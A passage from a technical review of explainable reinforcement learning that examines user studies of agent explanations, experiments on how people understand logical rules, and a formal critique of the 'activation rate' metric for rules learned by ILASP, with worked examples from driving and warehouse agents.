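The actionable group, whose explanations taught them something they could use, had an average test score of 0.129. The placebic group, who were told only that the best move was the best move, averaged 0.102, a significant difference (p = 0.024). For a person who solves a puzzle in two moves, these scores correspond to taking 30 seconds and 48 seconds. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the program, or how much they thought the explanations explained.

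An equivalent for the driving agent would be "the car slowed down because slowing down had the highest expected return". That is true of every action a deep Q-network takes after training, so it doesn't help a passenger predict when the car will brake next.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, with no reinforcement learning policy behind them. They discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, which left 70 people in the comparison of scores, while 96 people supplied ratings. Contrary to their predictions, the actionable group did not score significantly higher than the group without explanations, and the placebic explanations did not satisfy people more than no explanation. Their claim that users were equally satisfied is also too strong, because failing to find a difference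 among about a hundred people is weak evidence that there is none. The results support a narrower conclusion, that in this study the puzzle scores distinguished useful explanations from empty ones and the questionnaire ratings did not.

### Which limits belong to ratings

The most serious problem specific to asking people for their opinion is that a beginner may not know what a good explanation would contain. Shymanski and colleagues suspect this is why their chess players did not recognise the better explanations.

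The wording of a question may also affect ratings. "How well did the explanation help you understand the agent's goal?" is close to "How well did you understand the explanation?", and a hurried participant may answer the easier question. A sentence saying that Ms. Pacman will move left is easy to understand, which may partly explain why the method that produces such sentences was rated so highly in the goal experiment, though nobody has tested this. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may depend on who the participants are more than behaviour does, and that researchers often borrow recommended questionnaires without the survey design needed to use them properly.

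*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists rating scales that researchers developed themselves, rather than borrowed, among the commonly used tools. A "trust" score of 3.8 in one paper can't be compared with a 3.4 in another unless someone has checked that such scales measure trust.

### Which limits belong to every user study

Replacing ratings with tasks solves none of the following problems.

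The participants in a user study may be the wrong people to judge the explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) screened 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82. It excluded 19 because they left out necessary details of the study, and another 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge for the task, as when people without medical training evaluate a system that predicts breast cancer. Research on agents has a milder version of this problem, since crowdworkers who watch Ms. Pacman stand in for engineers who debug controllers, and the results may not transfer.

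Participants can also improve with practice during a study. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues showed people saliency maps for a Pacman agent and tested whether they could link the maps to the agent's behaviour. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. A nine-point gain from practice is as large as many of the differences between explanation methods, so the length of the test and the order of the questions can affect scores as much as the explanation does.

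Small samples are another limitation. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) split thirty people across three conditions, with ten in each. Larger studies cost more, but a single comparison is still fairly inexpensive. The goal experiment took a median of 14 minutes per person and paid £5 each, or £500 in total. The laboratory study with reward bars paid $20 per person and took up to 248 hours of participants' time in total.

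User studies would be too expensive for tracking how an agent's rules change during training, as Veronese and colleagues want to do. If they saved 200 checkpoints and wanted 400 answers about each, as in the goal experiment, they would need 80,000 answers. At 16 answers per person, that would take 5,000 people, £25,000 and nearly 1,200 hours, before fees to the recruiting platform. They could not simply reuse a small panel, because its members would improve with practice. Even with 400 answers per checkpoint, each accuracy estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, too large to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. They would also have to repeat the study whenever they changed a feature or retrained the agent, whereas a computer can recalculate the distance between two rule sets as often as needed.

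### Keeping people but measuring what they do

Gyevnar and Towers accept much of the criticism of user studies, but they want researchers to keep running studies with people and to measure how those people behave. They focus on actionability, which they define as the ability of an explanation to affect or change what people do. Taken literally, this definition would count a misleading explanation as a success if it changed what people do. Most of their concrete measures avoid this problem because they check whether people answer correctly or improve a score.

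Here are the measures they propose for debugging, applied to the car at the junction:

| Measure | Example for the driving agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Will the car brake, hold its speed or accelerate? | With few options, people can guess; one action reveals little about a long episode |
| Goal prediction | Is the car trying to arrive fast or to avoid collisions? | Researchers must train and describe several agents with different rewards |
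| Sub-goal prediction | Is the car now waiting for a gap? | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual prediction | What is the smallest change that would make it accelerate? | Checking that a change really is the smallest takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | How long does a reader need to answer? | Very noisy |

Next-action prediction is the easiest task to set up because researchers only need to run the policy on a set of states. But it can't be used to test explanations that mention the next action, since they give away the answer. Logical rules have this problem because the head of each rule names an action. If participants can see the rules during the test, it measures whether they can apply the rules, which is useful to know but doesn't show that they understand the agent. Counterfactual questions have a similar problem when used to test counterfactual explanations,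 which often contain the answer. These questions work better for decision trees and other readable policies, because people can change a condition in their heads and follow the consequences.

Giving participants more options makes a guess less likely to be right. In an expert study for *CausalXRL* (2026), participants chose an agent's strategic plan from eight possibilities, such as building a barracks and then more workers, so a guess would be right one time in eight. The researchers took the correct answer from how the game continued. This is one way to work without a definition of a sub-goal, but it assumes that the agent had been aiming for what it did next.

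The time participants take is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick answer can come from a clear explanation or from a participant who has given up. In the goal experiment, people who took longer overall were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.325).

Gyevnar and Towers suggest that studies of people working alongside an agent measure how well the team completes its task, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long they take. These outcomes are closer to what users care about, but a team can do well without any explanation, and conflicts between its members are hard to measure.

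This is why they recommend including a group with no explanation in every study. They note that in some studies, a plain description of the agent's next action could serve as that baseline. The goal experiment included such a description, and participants rated it nearly as highly as the best method. Shymanski and colleagues would go further and compare new explanations with empty ones, because reading an explanation can affect people in ways other than what they learn from it. In their own study, the screen blurred around each new message, which may have annoyed the participants who received explanations.

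Gyevnar and Towers want to keep ratings. People who dislike an explanation may never use it, and a rating can detect that. Researchers also need ratings to detect false confidence, by comparing how sure people were with how often they were right. An engineer who misreads an explanation but feels certain may approve a faulty controller instead of checking again, as an unsure engineer probably would.

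### What researchers can learn only from readers

Only a user study can show whether a particular group makes better decisions with the rules than without them, or how much information is too much for that group. Anderson and colleagues, for example, found effects that nobody could have derived from the content of the charts. At every decision, people given both kinds of explanation needed more extra time than the sum of the extra times for each kind alone. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

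Participants can also notice things that a study didn't plan to score. While the agent in that experiment was learning, its exploration sometimes made it attack its own side at random. After training it attacked friends only when it had no other choice, but its estimates still included heavy penalties for attacking friends, even for many actions that attacked enemies. Eight of the 124 participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward bars. One wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a future map full of friendly forts.

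The flaw did not show in the agent's ordinary choices, so rules learned from recordings of those choices could have a perfect activation rate without capturing the flaw.

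## Experiments with people: whether readers understand logical rules

Researchers have also tested whether people understand logical rules, mostly rules that define a concept or a strategy for a small game. These experiments are relevant to the common assumption that short rules are easy to understand. ILASP returns the shortest rule set that fits its examples, so if the assumption is wrong, its rules may be hard to understand despite being short.

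### A stricter standard than readability

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, as an ILP system does when it returns rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches those rules to a person, who then does better than someone who studied only the training data.

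The last comparison is demanding because even perfectly readable rules may add almost nothing to what people learn by watching the car. For example, people who watch twenty recorded drives might predict 60% of its actions, while people who also read the learned rules predict 61%.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) turned the criterion into an experiment. They define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly, when they can no longer see it. They modeled this on school reading tests, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it.

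The participants were 43 cognitive science students who already knew Prolog, a logic programming language. The task disguised the relation "grandparent" as a property in a fictitious chemistry, so nobody could rely on what they knew about families. Twenty-two of the students first tried to work out the definition from examples, and only one wrote a correct definition. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a set of questions about new cases. After seeing the rules that an ILP system called Metagol had learned, these 21 students averaged 5.24 on an equivalent set (p < 0.001).

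Practice could explain part of that gain, but the remaining 21 students, who saw the rules without taking the earlier test, still averaged 4.33.

The low starting score may make the rules look more useful than they were. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held between two given objects, so guessing yes or no on those five would average 2.5 correct answers. The students averaged 1.76, probably because they skipped questions or consistently followed a wrong idea. The difference is still large, and Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

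In a separate review also titled *Inductive Logic Programming at 30*, Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and Muggleton write that people can easily read logic programs, and cite this result directly afterward. This result supports a much narrower claim, that students with a background in Prolog can apply a few short rules for one concept.

### When rules help and when they harm

Rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of learned rules as a difference between two accuracies:

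$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

Here $C_{ex}$ is the accuracy of people who studied an explanation derived from the rules, and $C$ is the accuracy of people who studied only examples. A positive difference means the rules helped, and a negative one means they hurt accuracy.

The program MIPlain learned to win at noughts and crosses by playing it. When a player can win in two moves, its strategy is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, and the predicate `number_of_pairs` counts them. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other.

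Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, produced no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suspect that the adults already played too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players occupy nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people notice that it has exactly the same structure as noughts and crosses.

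Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on different positions, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone found out which move was right, and one group also saw an explanation in English and pictures. The researchers had translated this explanation from MIPlain's rules, with some manual adjustments. Of the 90 online participants, the researchers analyzed only the 58 with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

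The explanations made no significant difference in positions that a player could win in one move. People with explanations did better than people without them in positions that took two moves to win (p = 0.028). In positions that took three moves, both groups started at the same level, but the group with explanations did worse after training (p = 0.005). The paper's text gives p-values for these results but not average scores. A further sample of students is too small to add anything, since it compared only two people with seven.

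Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which consists of two limits. One concerns how much a person can learn. They assume that people learn a strategy by searching through possible rule sets, and they estimate the number of possibilities as

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

where $n$ is the number of rules, $m$ the number of templates a rule can follow, $p$ the number of predicates, and $j$ the largest number of conditions in a rule. For the Island Game $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so every extra rule multiplies the space by 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven rules of the three-move strategy give about 34 billion. Because the templates and predicates stay the same, the formula ranks these strategies exactly as a simple count of rules would.

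The researchers judged from participants' written descriptions that the online group could take in about two rules and the students about four. The three-move strategy exceeds both limits, and they attribute the harm to people learning only part of it. But they estimated the limits from the same experiment they used to confirm them, so the idea still needs a test on new people and another game.

The other limit concerns the mental work of applying a rule. The estimate of this work is the total number of symbols in everything a computer evaluates while it runs the rule. For finding one legal move, the total is 34. The question contributes 12, including the nine squares of the board, the question together with its answer contributes 21, and the report of success contributes 1. A rule should help only if its total is lower than the total for solving the problem from the basic rules of the game.

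This fits the results for the shorter strategies. The one-move strategy is to look for a move that wins, which people would do anyway, so it saves no work. The two-move strategy saves work because the player only has to count pairs instead of imagining each move and every possible reply.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the vocabulary. It treats `number_of_pairs` as a single step, although a player must check eight possible lines to count the pairs. The experiment also compares only three strategies, and length and depth of planning increase together across them, so it can't determine which one caused the harm.

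### Longer rules are slower to use

An earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues allows a more direct look at length. Seventy-eight students read programs for four family relations and answered seven questions about each. The relation had the neutral name `p`, so they had to work out its meaning from rules such as this one:

```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The researchers measure textual complexity by counting every occurrence of a predicate, function or variable. This rule has three predicates and six occurrences of variables, so its complexity is 9. Each program came in two versions. One wrote out every combination of father and mother, and the other used a helper predicate, `p1`, that stood for "parent". Applying their measure to the printed programs, and averaging the scores they report across both versions, gives these figures:

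| Relation | Complexity without helper | Complexity with helper | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

Program length predicts these scores poorly. Students did best on the great-grandparent relation, which has by far the longest program when written out, and worst on the ancestor relation. The ancestor program is recursive, meaning that one of its rules refers to the relation it defines. Under that rule, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. Only 32 of the 78 students correctly named the relation this program described.

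All participants saw the four relations in the order of the table, so practice may have raised the later scores and tiredness may have lowered the last one. The rules also appeared again alongside the first question, so the test partly measured whether participants could apply rules they could still see. This departs from the researchers' own definition of comprehensibility.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, controlled the form of the rules more tightly. They wrote decision sets (collections of if-then rules) by hand about the meals or medicines that suit imaginary aliens, so that participants had no relevant knowledge to draw on. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments. Of these 900 people, they kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over an answer. With the rules on screen,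 participants predicted a recommendation, checked a given one, or judged whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the recommendation.

Each additional line of rules added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds to people's response time, and each additional term in a rule's outcome added 1.6 to 2.4 seconds. The experiment used two settings, meals and medicines, and these effects were significant in only one of them after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

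Rule length had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy ahead of speed, and they expect that under a time limit people would make mistakes instead of slowing down. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which may have removed the people most likely to struggle with long rules.

The type of question affected accuracy more than the form of the rules did. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering correctly were about a fifth to a quarter as high for questions about a change as for simple predictions. A rule set that helps people predict an action may therefore be much less useful to an engineer who wants to know what would have changed the action.

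Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared rules with decision trees and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) summarize that study in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, reporting that people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently as the models grew, though the relationship was weaker in some parts of the study. Muggleton and colleagues add that people did significantly better with tables than with the other formats on all three measures and also preferred them. Both length and layout therefore mattered in that study, and counting conditions does not measure layout.

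Dependencies between rules may also affect how well readers understand them. Muggleton and colleagues recount that Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared decision sets with decision lists, where a rule applies only if no rule above it does. People given decision sets were three times as accurate as people given decision lists when they used the rules to describe a class in writing. The driving rule `faster :- not slower` creates a similar dependency, because a reader has to rule out every reason for braking before applying it.

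### New concepts cost more than repetition

Some ILP systems can invent helper predicates such as `p1`, which Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and Muggleton say make programs smaller and improve their predictions. In the family experiment, a helper cut the great-grandparent program from 96 symbols to 24, but Muggleton and colleagues found no general benefit for readers. The best result was for the great-grandparent program, among students who saw abstract names in place of "father" and "mother" and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. Those with the helper scored 1.59 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

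Students who correctly named a relation scored higher. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Recognising a familiar concept may help people answer, or people who can work out the answers may find it easier to recognise the concept. Asking students to name the relation before the questions didn't improve their scores, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

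Lage and colleagues found that new concepts clearly slowed people down. They varied the number of "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Each additional chunk added about 6 seconds to response time, five or six times as much as an additional line. Every participant answered some questions in which the rules defined each chunk once under its own name and others in which the rules spelled out the full combination each time. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the named version. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that people may find one long line quicker to use than a short line plus a definition elsewhere.

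Repeating a single condition in several rules had no significant effect on response time. Designers of rule learners often try to reduce this repetition, but on this evidence they would help readers more by limiting the number of new concepts.

The `number_of_pairs` predicate in the Island Game also stood for a new concept, yet the two-move strategy that used it helped people. One difference is that everyone in that experiment learned what a pair was before they saw the explanations. The students in the family experiment had to work out the meaning of `p1`, and the alien rules introduced new names in the middle of a timed question. A concept may save readers work if they already know it but add work if they have to look it up. No experiment here varied prior teaching directly, so this is a guess.

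### Short rules can be less convincing

People can understand a rule and still not believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by the mistakes people make when applying a model, from plausibility, which is how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation. Two of their learned rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms show the difference. Under the first, a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul. The second has five conditions: the veil is white, the gills are close together, the mushroom does not bruise, the stalk has a single ring, and the stalk is silky above the ring.

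In the data, the one-condition rule picks out 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the five-condition rule picks out 2,192. Neither picks out any edible ones. The short rule is easier to apply, but Fürnkranz and colleagues think rules like the long one look more convincing because they describe the mushroom more fully.

Five experiments tested whether people prefer shorter rules. Participants saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered the same or a similar number of cases. In total, 390 people made 2,958 judgments about rules on mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities. They did not prefer the shorter rules in general, and in two of the four domains they weakly preferred the longer ones.

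Participants were told that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct, and the researchers chose domains in which most people could not have checked. The study therefore measured how believable people found the rules, and it has the same weakness as other ratings. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the result to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. An engineer might likewise trust a long braking rule just because it is detailed.

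### Which computed properties predicted performance

A program could calculate every property in this table without any readers. The table compares how well each one predicted what readers did.

| Property | Relation to speed | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules or lines | About 1 second per line | None for the alien rules; harm from the seven-rule game strategy |
| Total symbols | Not tested separately | Did not match the order of scores for family relations |
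| Repeated conditions | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| New concepts | About 6 seconds each | No significant effect for the alien rules; no general benefit in the family experiment |
| Recursion | Not tested separately | Lowest scores, though always in last place |
| Estimated work to apply a rule | Not tested | Consistent with the one-move and two-move results |

Length is at best a weak measure of how easy rules are to understand. It predicts how long people take better than whether they answer correctly, and the number of new concepts matters more than length even for time. A very long rule set is still likely to be hard to understand, as the three-move strategy suggests. But these experiments give no reason to expect that people will understand a program of four literals better than one of five, even though ILASP would choose the shorter one.

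### From games and classification to a trained agent

The rules in the family and Island Game experiments were correct, because the definitions matched the family relations and the strategies won the game. But rules learned from an agent's recordings only approximate its policy, so someone who applies the Intersection rules perfectly will still mispredict the car wherever the rules differ from the policy.

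The prediction task with the aliens is the closest match to reading such rules, because in both cases the reader checks conditions and finds an outcome. The ranking of lines, repetitions and new concepts may therefore carry over. The times probably won't, because each alien question involved only three observations, whereas the driving rules contain variables that can stand for any of fifteen vehicles. To make sure that `slower :- obs_is_crossing(V), obs_is_close(V, 20)` does not fire, a reader may need up to 30 checks, two for each vehicle. An estimate of mental work like the one for the Island Game would therefore rise with traffic, even though the rule's length stays at three literals.

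Readers also know far more about driving than about alien diets. That knowledge could help them, or it could lead them to misread a rule as the sensible instruction they expect. None of these experiments tested how people respond when rules derive two actions at once or no action, which can happen with rules learned from an agent.

Ai and colleagues point out that an explanation of a decision in a sequence has to cover its effect on later states as well as the current state. MIPlain's three-move strategy does this by building on the two-move strategy, which also makes it long. Braking rules can stay short partly because they leave out the purpose of braking.

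Researchers could apply Michie's criterion directly to a driving agent. One group would watch recorded drives, and another would watch the same drives and read the learned rules. The researchers would then take the rules away and ask both groups to predict the car's actions in new scenes. They would score the predictions against the policy's actions, so readers would get no credit for following a rule where it differs from what the car does.

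## Formal analysis: activation rate and feature coverage

Veronese and colleagues calculate an action's activation rate by taking every recorded step at which the agent performed the action and finding the share for which the rules derive it from the context.

For a single rule $r$ with head $h$, the definition amounts to

$$\alpha(r) = \frac{\sum_{(s,a)} \mathbb{1}\{a = h \text{ and } h \in AS_r(F(s))\}}{\sum_{(s,a)} \mathbb{1}\{a = h\}}$$

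The sums run over every pair of state $s$ and action $a$ in all the traces. $F(s)$ is the context of the state, $AS_r(F(s))$ is the answer set that rule $r$ alone produces from that context, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Several rules can share a head, so there is also a rate for each action $x$, which uses the whole rule set $H$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\sum_{(s,a)} \mathbb{1}\{a = x \text{ and } x \in AS_H(F(s))\}}{\sum_{(s,a)} \mathbb{1}\{a = x\}}$$

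Veronese and colleagues suggest that the rate shows which actions the agent is more confident about. A natural measure of a deep Q-network's confidence would be the gap between its estimates for the best and second-best actions, but neither formula uses those estimates. The `idle` action could have by far the highest estimate every time the network chooses it, and still have a low rate if that choice depended on something the features can't express, such as the car's own speed.

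### Recall without precision

Activation rate is what machine learning usually calls recall. It is the fraction of steps with a given agent action on which the rules also derive that action. Precision is the fraction of steps with a given derived action on which the agent also took that action. The activation rate for `faster` ignores steps on which the agent did something else, so a rule can derive `faster` on all of those steps without lowering the rate.

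Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the car speeds up on four and slows down on six. Here are three possible rules for `faster`:

| Rule for `faster` | Fires on the 4 `faster` steps | Fires on the 6 `slower` steps | Activation rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Empty body | 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Two conditions | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The rule with an empty body is the statement `faster`, which holds in every state. Its activation rate is therefore perfect, but it contains no information about when the car accelerates. The rule with two conditions has the lowest rate of the three, although the car sped up every time that rule fired.

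Banning rules with empty bodies would not help much. The driving vocabulary lets distances start at 0, so `faster :- obs_is_far(V, 0)` holds whenever there is another vehicle on the road. Rules with a variable in the head can have the same problem. In the Pac-Man study, the action was `move(Dir)`, where `Dir` is a direction. A hypothetical rule that derives a move in every direction without a wall would have an activation rate of 1.0 for any Pac-Man that never walks into walls, even though it derives four moves at every crossroads.

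An activation rate is easier to interpret next to the share of all steps on which the rule fires. The rule with one condition fires on six of the ten steps. If it fired on a random 60% of steps, its expected activation rate would be 0.6. Its actual rate of 0.75 is 1.25 times that. Dividing its precision, 0.5, by the share of steps on which the car accelerates, 0.4, also gives 1.25. For the empty rule, both measures equal the values expected by chance.

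Veronese and colleagues write that activation rate highlights "both the relevance and precision of specific rules". The formula does not measure precision in the technical sense, though they may be using the word loosely.

Researchers who learn rules from knowledge graphs, large collections of facts such as "Bob lives in London", have long used a pair of scores for this reason. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) defines these scores, head coverage and confidence. In its example rule, people speak a language spoken where they live. If a graph lists 100 pairs of a person and a language they speak, and the rule predicts 80 pairs, 60 of which are on the list, its head coverage is 60/100 = 0.6 and its confidence is 60/80 = 0.75. Head coverage has the same form as activation rate. *Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) equates head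 coverage with recall and confidence with precision.

AMIE, a well-known rule learner for knowledge graphs, needs both head coverage and confidence. According to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), it starts from rules with an empty body and adds conditions. An added condition can remove cases in which a rule fires but never create new ones, so it cannot raise head coverage. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) explains that AMIE uses this property to save time, and by default stops extending a rule once its head coverage drops below 1%. AMIE adds conditions to raise confidence. As Eiter and colleagues describe the algorithm, it returns an extended rule only if its confidence is higher than that of the rule it came from. A learner that optimised activation rate alone would have no reason to add conditions. Users can also set minimums for both scores, and *Rule2Text*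 (2025) set each at 0.1.

Precision is also easier to calculate for an agent than for a knowledge graph. A graph may lack some true facts, so a prediction that isn't in the graph may still be correct, and AMIE relies on an extra assumption about which parts of the graph are complete. A trace records the agent's action at every step, so if a rule derives `faster` and the car braked, the prediction is certainly wrong, at least for a policy that always acts the same way in the same state.

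### How excluded actions help

ILASP's training examples do penalise false derivations, because each one excludes the actions the agent did not take. Under the strict version of the search, the statement `faster` could not appear in the result for the ten-step trace, because it would violate all six examples in which the car slowed down.

With noisy data the protection is weaker, because the tolerant search can leave an example uncovered at the price of its penalty. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses this kind of search and accepts any rule set whose total of literals and penalties is finite, so only an example with an infinite penalty is sure to be covered. Give each of the ten steps a penalty of 1 and compare some candidates:

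| Rule set | Literals | Uncovered steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| `faster` and `slower`, both without conditions | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| `faster` without conditions | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| `slower` without conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| An accurate set with seven literals | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The exclusions rule out the set that always derives both actions. That set would have an activation rate of 1.0 for each action, but it covers no examples and does worse than having no rules. `slower` on its own is still allowed, and it has the lowest total, 5. With a penalty of 2 per step, its total rises to 9 while the accurate set's stays at 7, so the search returns the accurate set. The penalty, which the researchers choose, can therefore determine whether ILASP learns when the car brakes or only that it usually brakes.

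The protection also depends on what the bodies of rules may contain. Consider the program

```
faster :- not slower.
slower :- not faster.
```

It has two answer sets, one with `faster` and one with `slower`, like the coin program that Law and colleagues use to introduce ILASP. An example counts as covered if at least one answer set matches it, so these four literals cover all ten steps, for a total of 4, without giving a reason for either action. Veronese and colleagues avoid this by allowing only features and numeric comparisons in rule bodies, not actions. Their formulas also depend on this restriction because they refer to "the" answer set, which would be ambiguous if there were two.

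Even a strict search checks for false derivations only on the steps it learned from. Veronese and colleagues also propose measuring activation rates in environments where the agent did not train, to test whether the rules transfer. On those new traces, there is no penalty for a rule that fires at the wrong moment. A rule set written by hand, or learned by a program without exclusions, would not be checked for false derivations on any steps, so its activation rates would not be comparable with those of ILASP's rules.

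### One score for a whole rule set

Veronese and colleagues write that the activation rate of a whole rule set is the sum of the rates of either its actions or its rules. The two sums can differ, and both can exceed 1.

The earlier ten-step trace illustrates this with three rules. One `faster` rule fires on steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, another fires only on steps 2 and 3, and a `slower` rule fires on steps 7 to 10.

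| Steps | Agent's action | The rules derive |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | `faster` | `faster` |
| 4 | `faster` | nothing |
| 5, 6 | `slower` | `faster` |
| 7 | `slower` | `faster` and `slower` |
| 8, 9, 10 | `slower` | `slower` |

The two `faster` rules have activation rates of 0.75 and 0.5, and the `slower` rule has a rate of 4/6, or about 0.67. The sum over rules is 1.92. The second `faster` rule fires only on steps where the first does, so the rate for `faster` as an action is still 0.75, and the sum over actions is 1.42. The two sums would be equal if no two rules for the same action fired together on a step where the agent took that action.

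The sum over actions can be as high as the number of actions, and the sum over rules as high as the number of rules. The sum over rules therefore can't be used to compare rule sets of different lengths, because the longer set has a higher maximum and redundant rules raise its score. The paper reports its whole-set scores as percentages, up to almost 30% for the warehouse task. If that figure is a sum over four actions, the average rate per action is under 8%. If it is already an average, the rules capture far more of the agent's behaviour.

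A better-behaved score is the pooled share of steps on which the rules derive the agent's action, where $n$ is the total number of steps:

$$\alpha_{\text{pool}}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a)} \mathbb{1}\{a \in AS_H(F(s))\}$$

This lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 7/10, because the rules derive the agent's action on steps 1 to 3 and 7 to 10. It equals the average of the action rates, weighted by how often the agent takes each action: 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.7.

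The pooled share is still a form of recall, so rules that derive every action in every state would score 1.0. A stricter count accepts a step only if the rules derive the agent's action and no other. Step 7 then fails, and the score drops to 0.6. The stricter score is the share of steps that ILASP would count as covered, so anyone who has run the learner can already calculate it.

Overlap also complicates the use of activation rate to rank rules. Veronese and colleagues suggest that a rule's activation rate may indicate its importance, and that a rarely activated rule may be redundant. In the example, the second `faster` rule has a rate of 0.5, but deleting it would not change what the program derives. A braking rule with a rate of only 0.01 may be the only one that covers a car running a red light. One can test whether a rule is redundant by deleting it and recalculating the rate for its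 action.

### Rare actions

The denominator of the activation rate is the number of times the agent took the action. If the agent never took it, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The ten-step trace contains no `idle` step, so strictly speaking the sum of the rates over all three driving actions is undefined too.

The rate varies widely when it is computed from few steps. If an action occurs only once, its rate can only be 0 or 1. For a rate of 0.75 from four steps, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.95, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for the same rate from 400 steps. Both intervals assume that the steps are independent, but consecutive steps of one drive are usually alike, so the true uncertainty is larger.

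A rare action may have an activation rate of zero because the learner's scoring favors short rules, rather than because the agent acts erratically. Suppose the agent idles on two steps out of a thousand and every step has a penalty of 1. Any `idle` rule with at least one condition adds at least two literals and removes at most two points of penalty, so including it cannot improve the total score in a tolerant search. If the search leaves the rule out, the activation rate of `idle` is 0, even if the car idled for an obvious reason both times.

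In the Pac-Man study, Veronese and colleagues left the action "stop" out of the learning task because the agent rarely used it. That is sensible for learning, but it means a single stop can sharply lower an average of the activation rates of all five actions. Suppose the four moves each have a rate of 0.8 and Pac-Man never stops in a trace of 1,000 steps. The average over the actions that occur is 0.8. If Pac-Man stops once, "stop" enters the average with a rate of 0, and the average falls to 0.64. The share pooled over all steps would fall by only about 0.0008.

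The pooled share has the opposite weakness, because frequent actions dominate it. If a car holds its speed on 95% of steps, the one-word program `idle` has a pooled share of 0.95 even though it misses every decision to brake. Publishing the number of steps next to each action's rate would let readers see both problems.

### Ten rules for a warehouse robot

The longest rule set that Veronese and colleagues print comes from RWARE, a simulated warehouse in which two robots fetch shelves. At any time, two of the 32 shelves are "good", meaning ready for delivery. The robots earn a reward whenever one brings a good shelf to a goal cell, and then have to put the shelf back. Each robot can drive forward, turn left, turn right or load. If it is already carrying a shelf, loading puts the shelf down.

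The vocabulary has four features. `ego` gives what the robot is carrying, and `good_shelf`, `agent` and `goal` each give a direction and a distance from 0 to 3 cells, which is as far as a robot can see. The rules below, for one robot at the end of its most successful training run, have the printed conditions in words:

| Action | Robot carries | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| forward | nothing | good shelf north, distance ≤ 1 |
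| forward | good shelf | good shelf east, distance ≥ 3 |
| forward | good shelf | other robot east, distance ≥ 0 |
| forward | bad shelf | other robot west, distance ≥ 0 |
| left | nothing | good shelf south, distance ≤ 2; good shelf north, distance ≤ 3 |
| left | nothing | good shelf south, distance ≤ 0; good shelf west, distance ≥ 0 |
| left | bad shelf | goal south, distance ≤ 0 |
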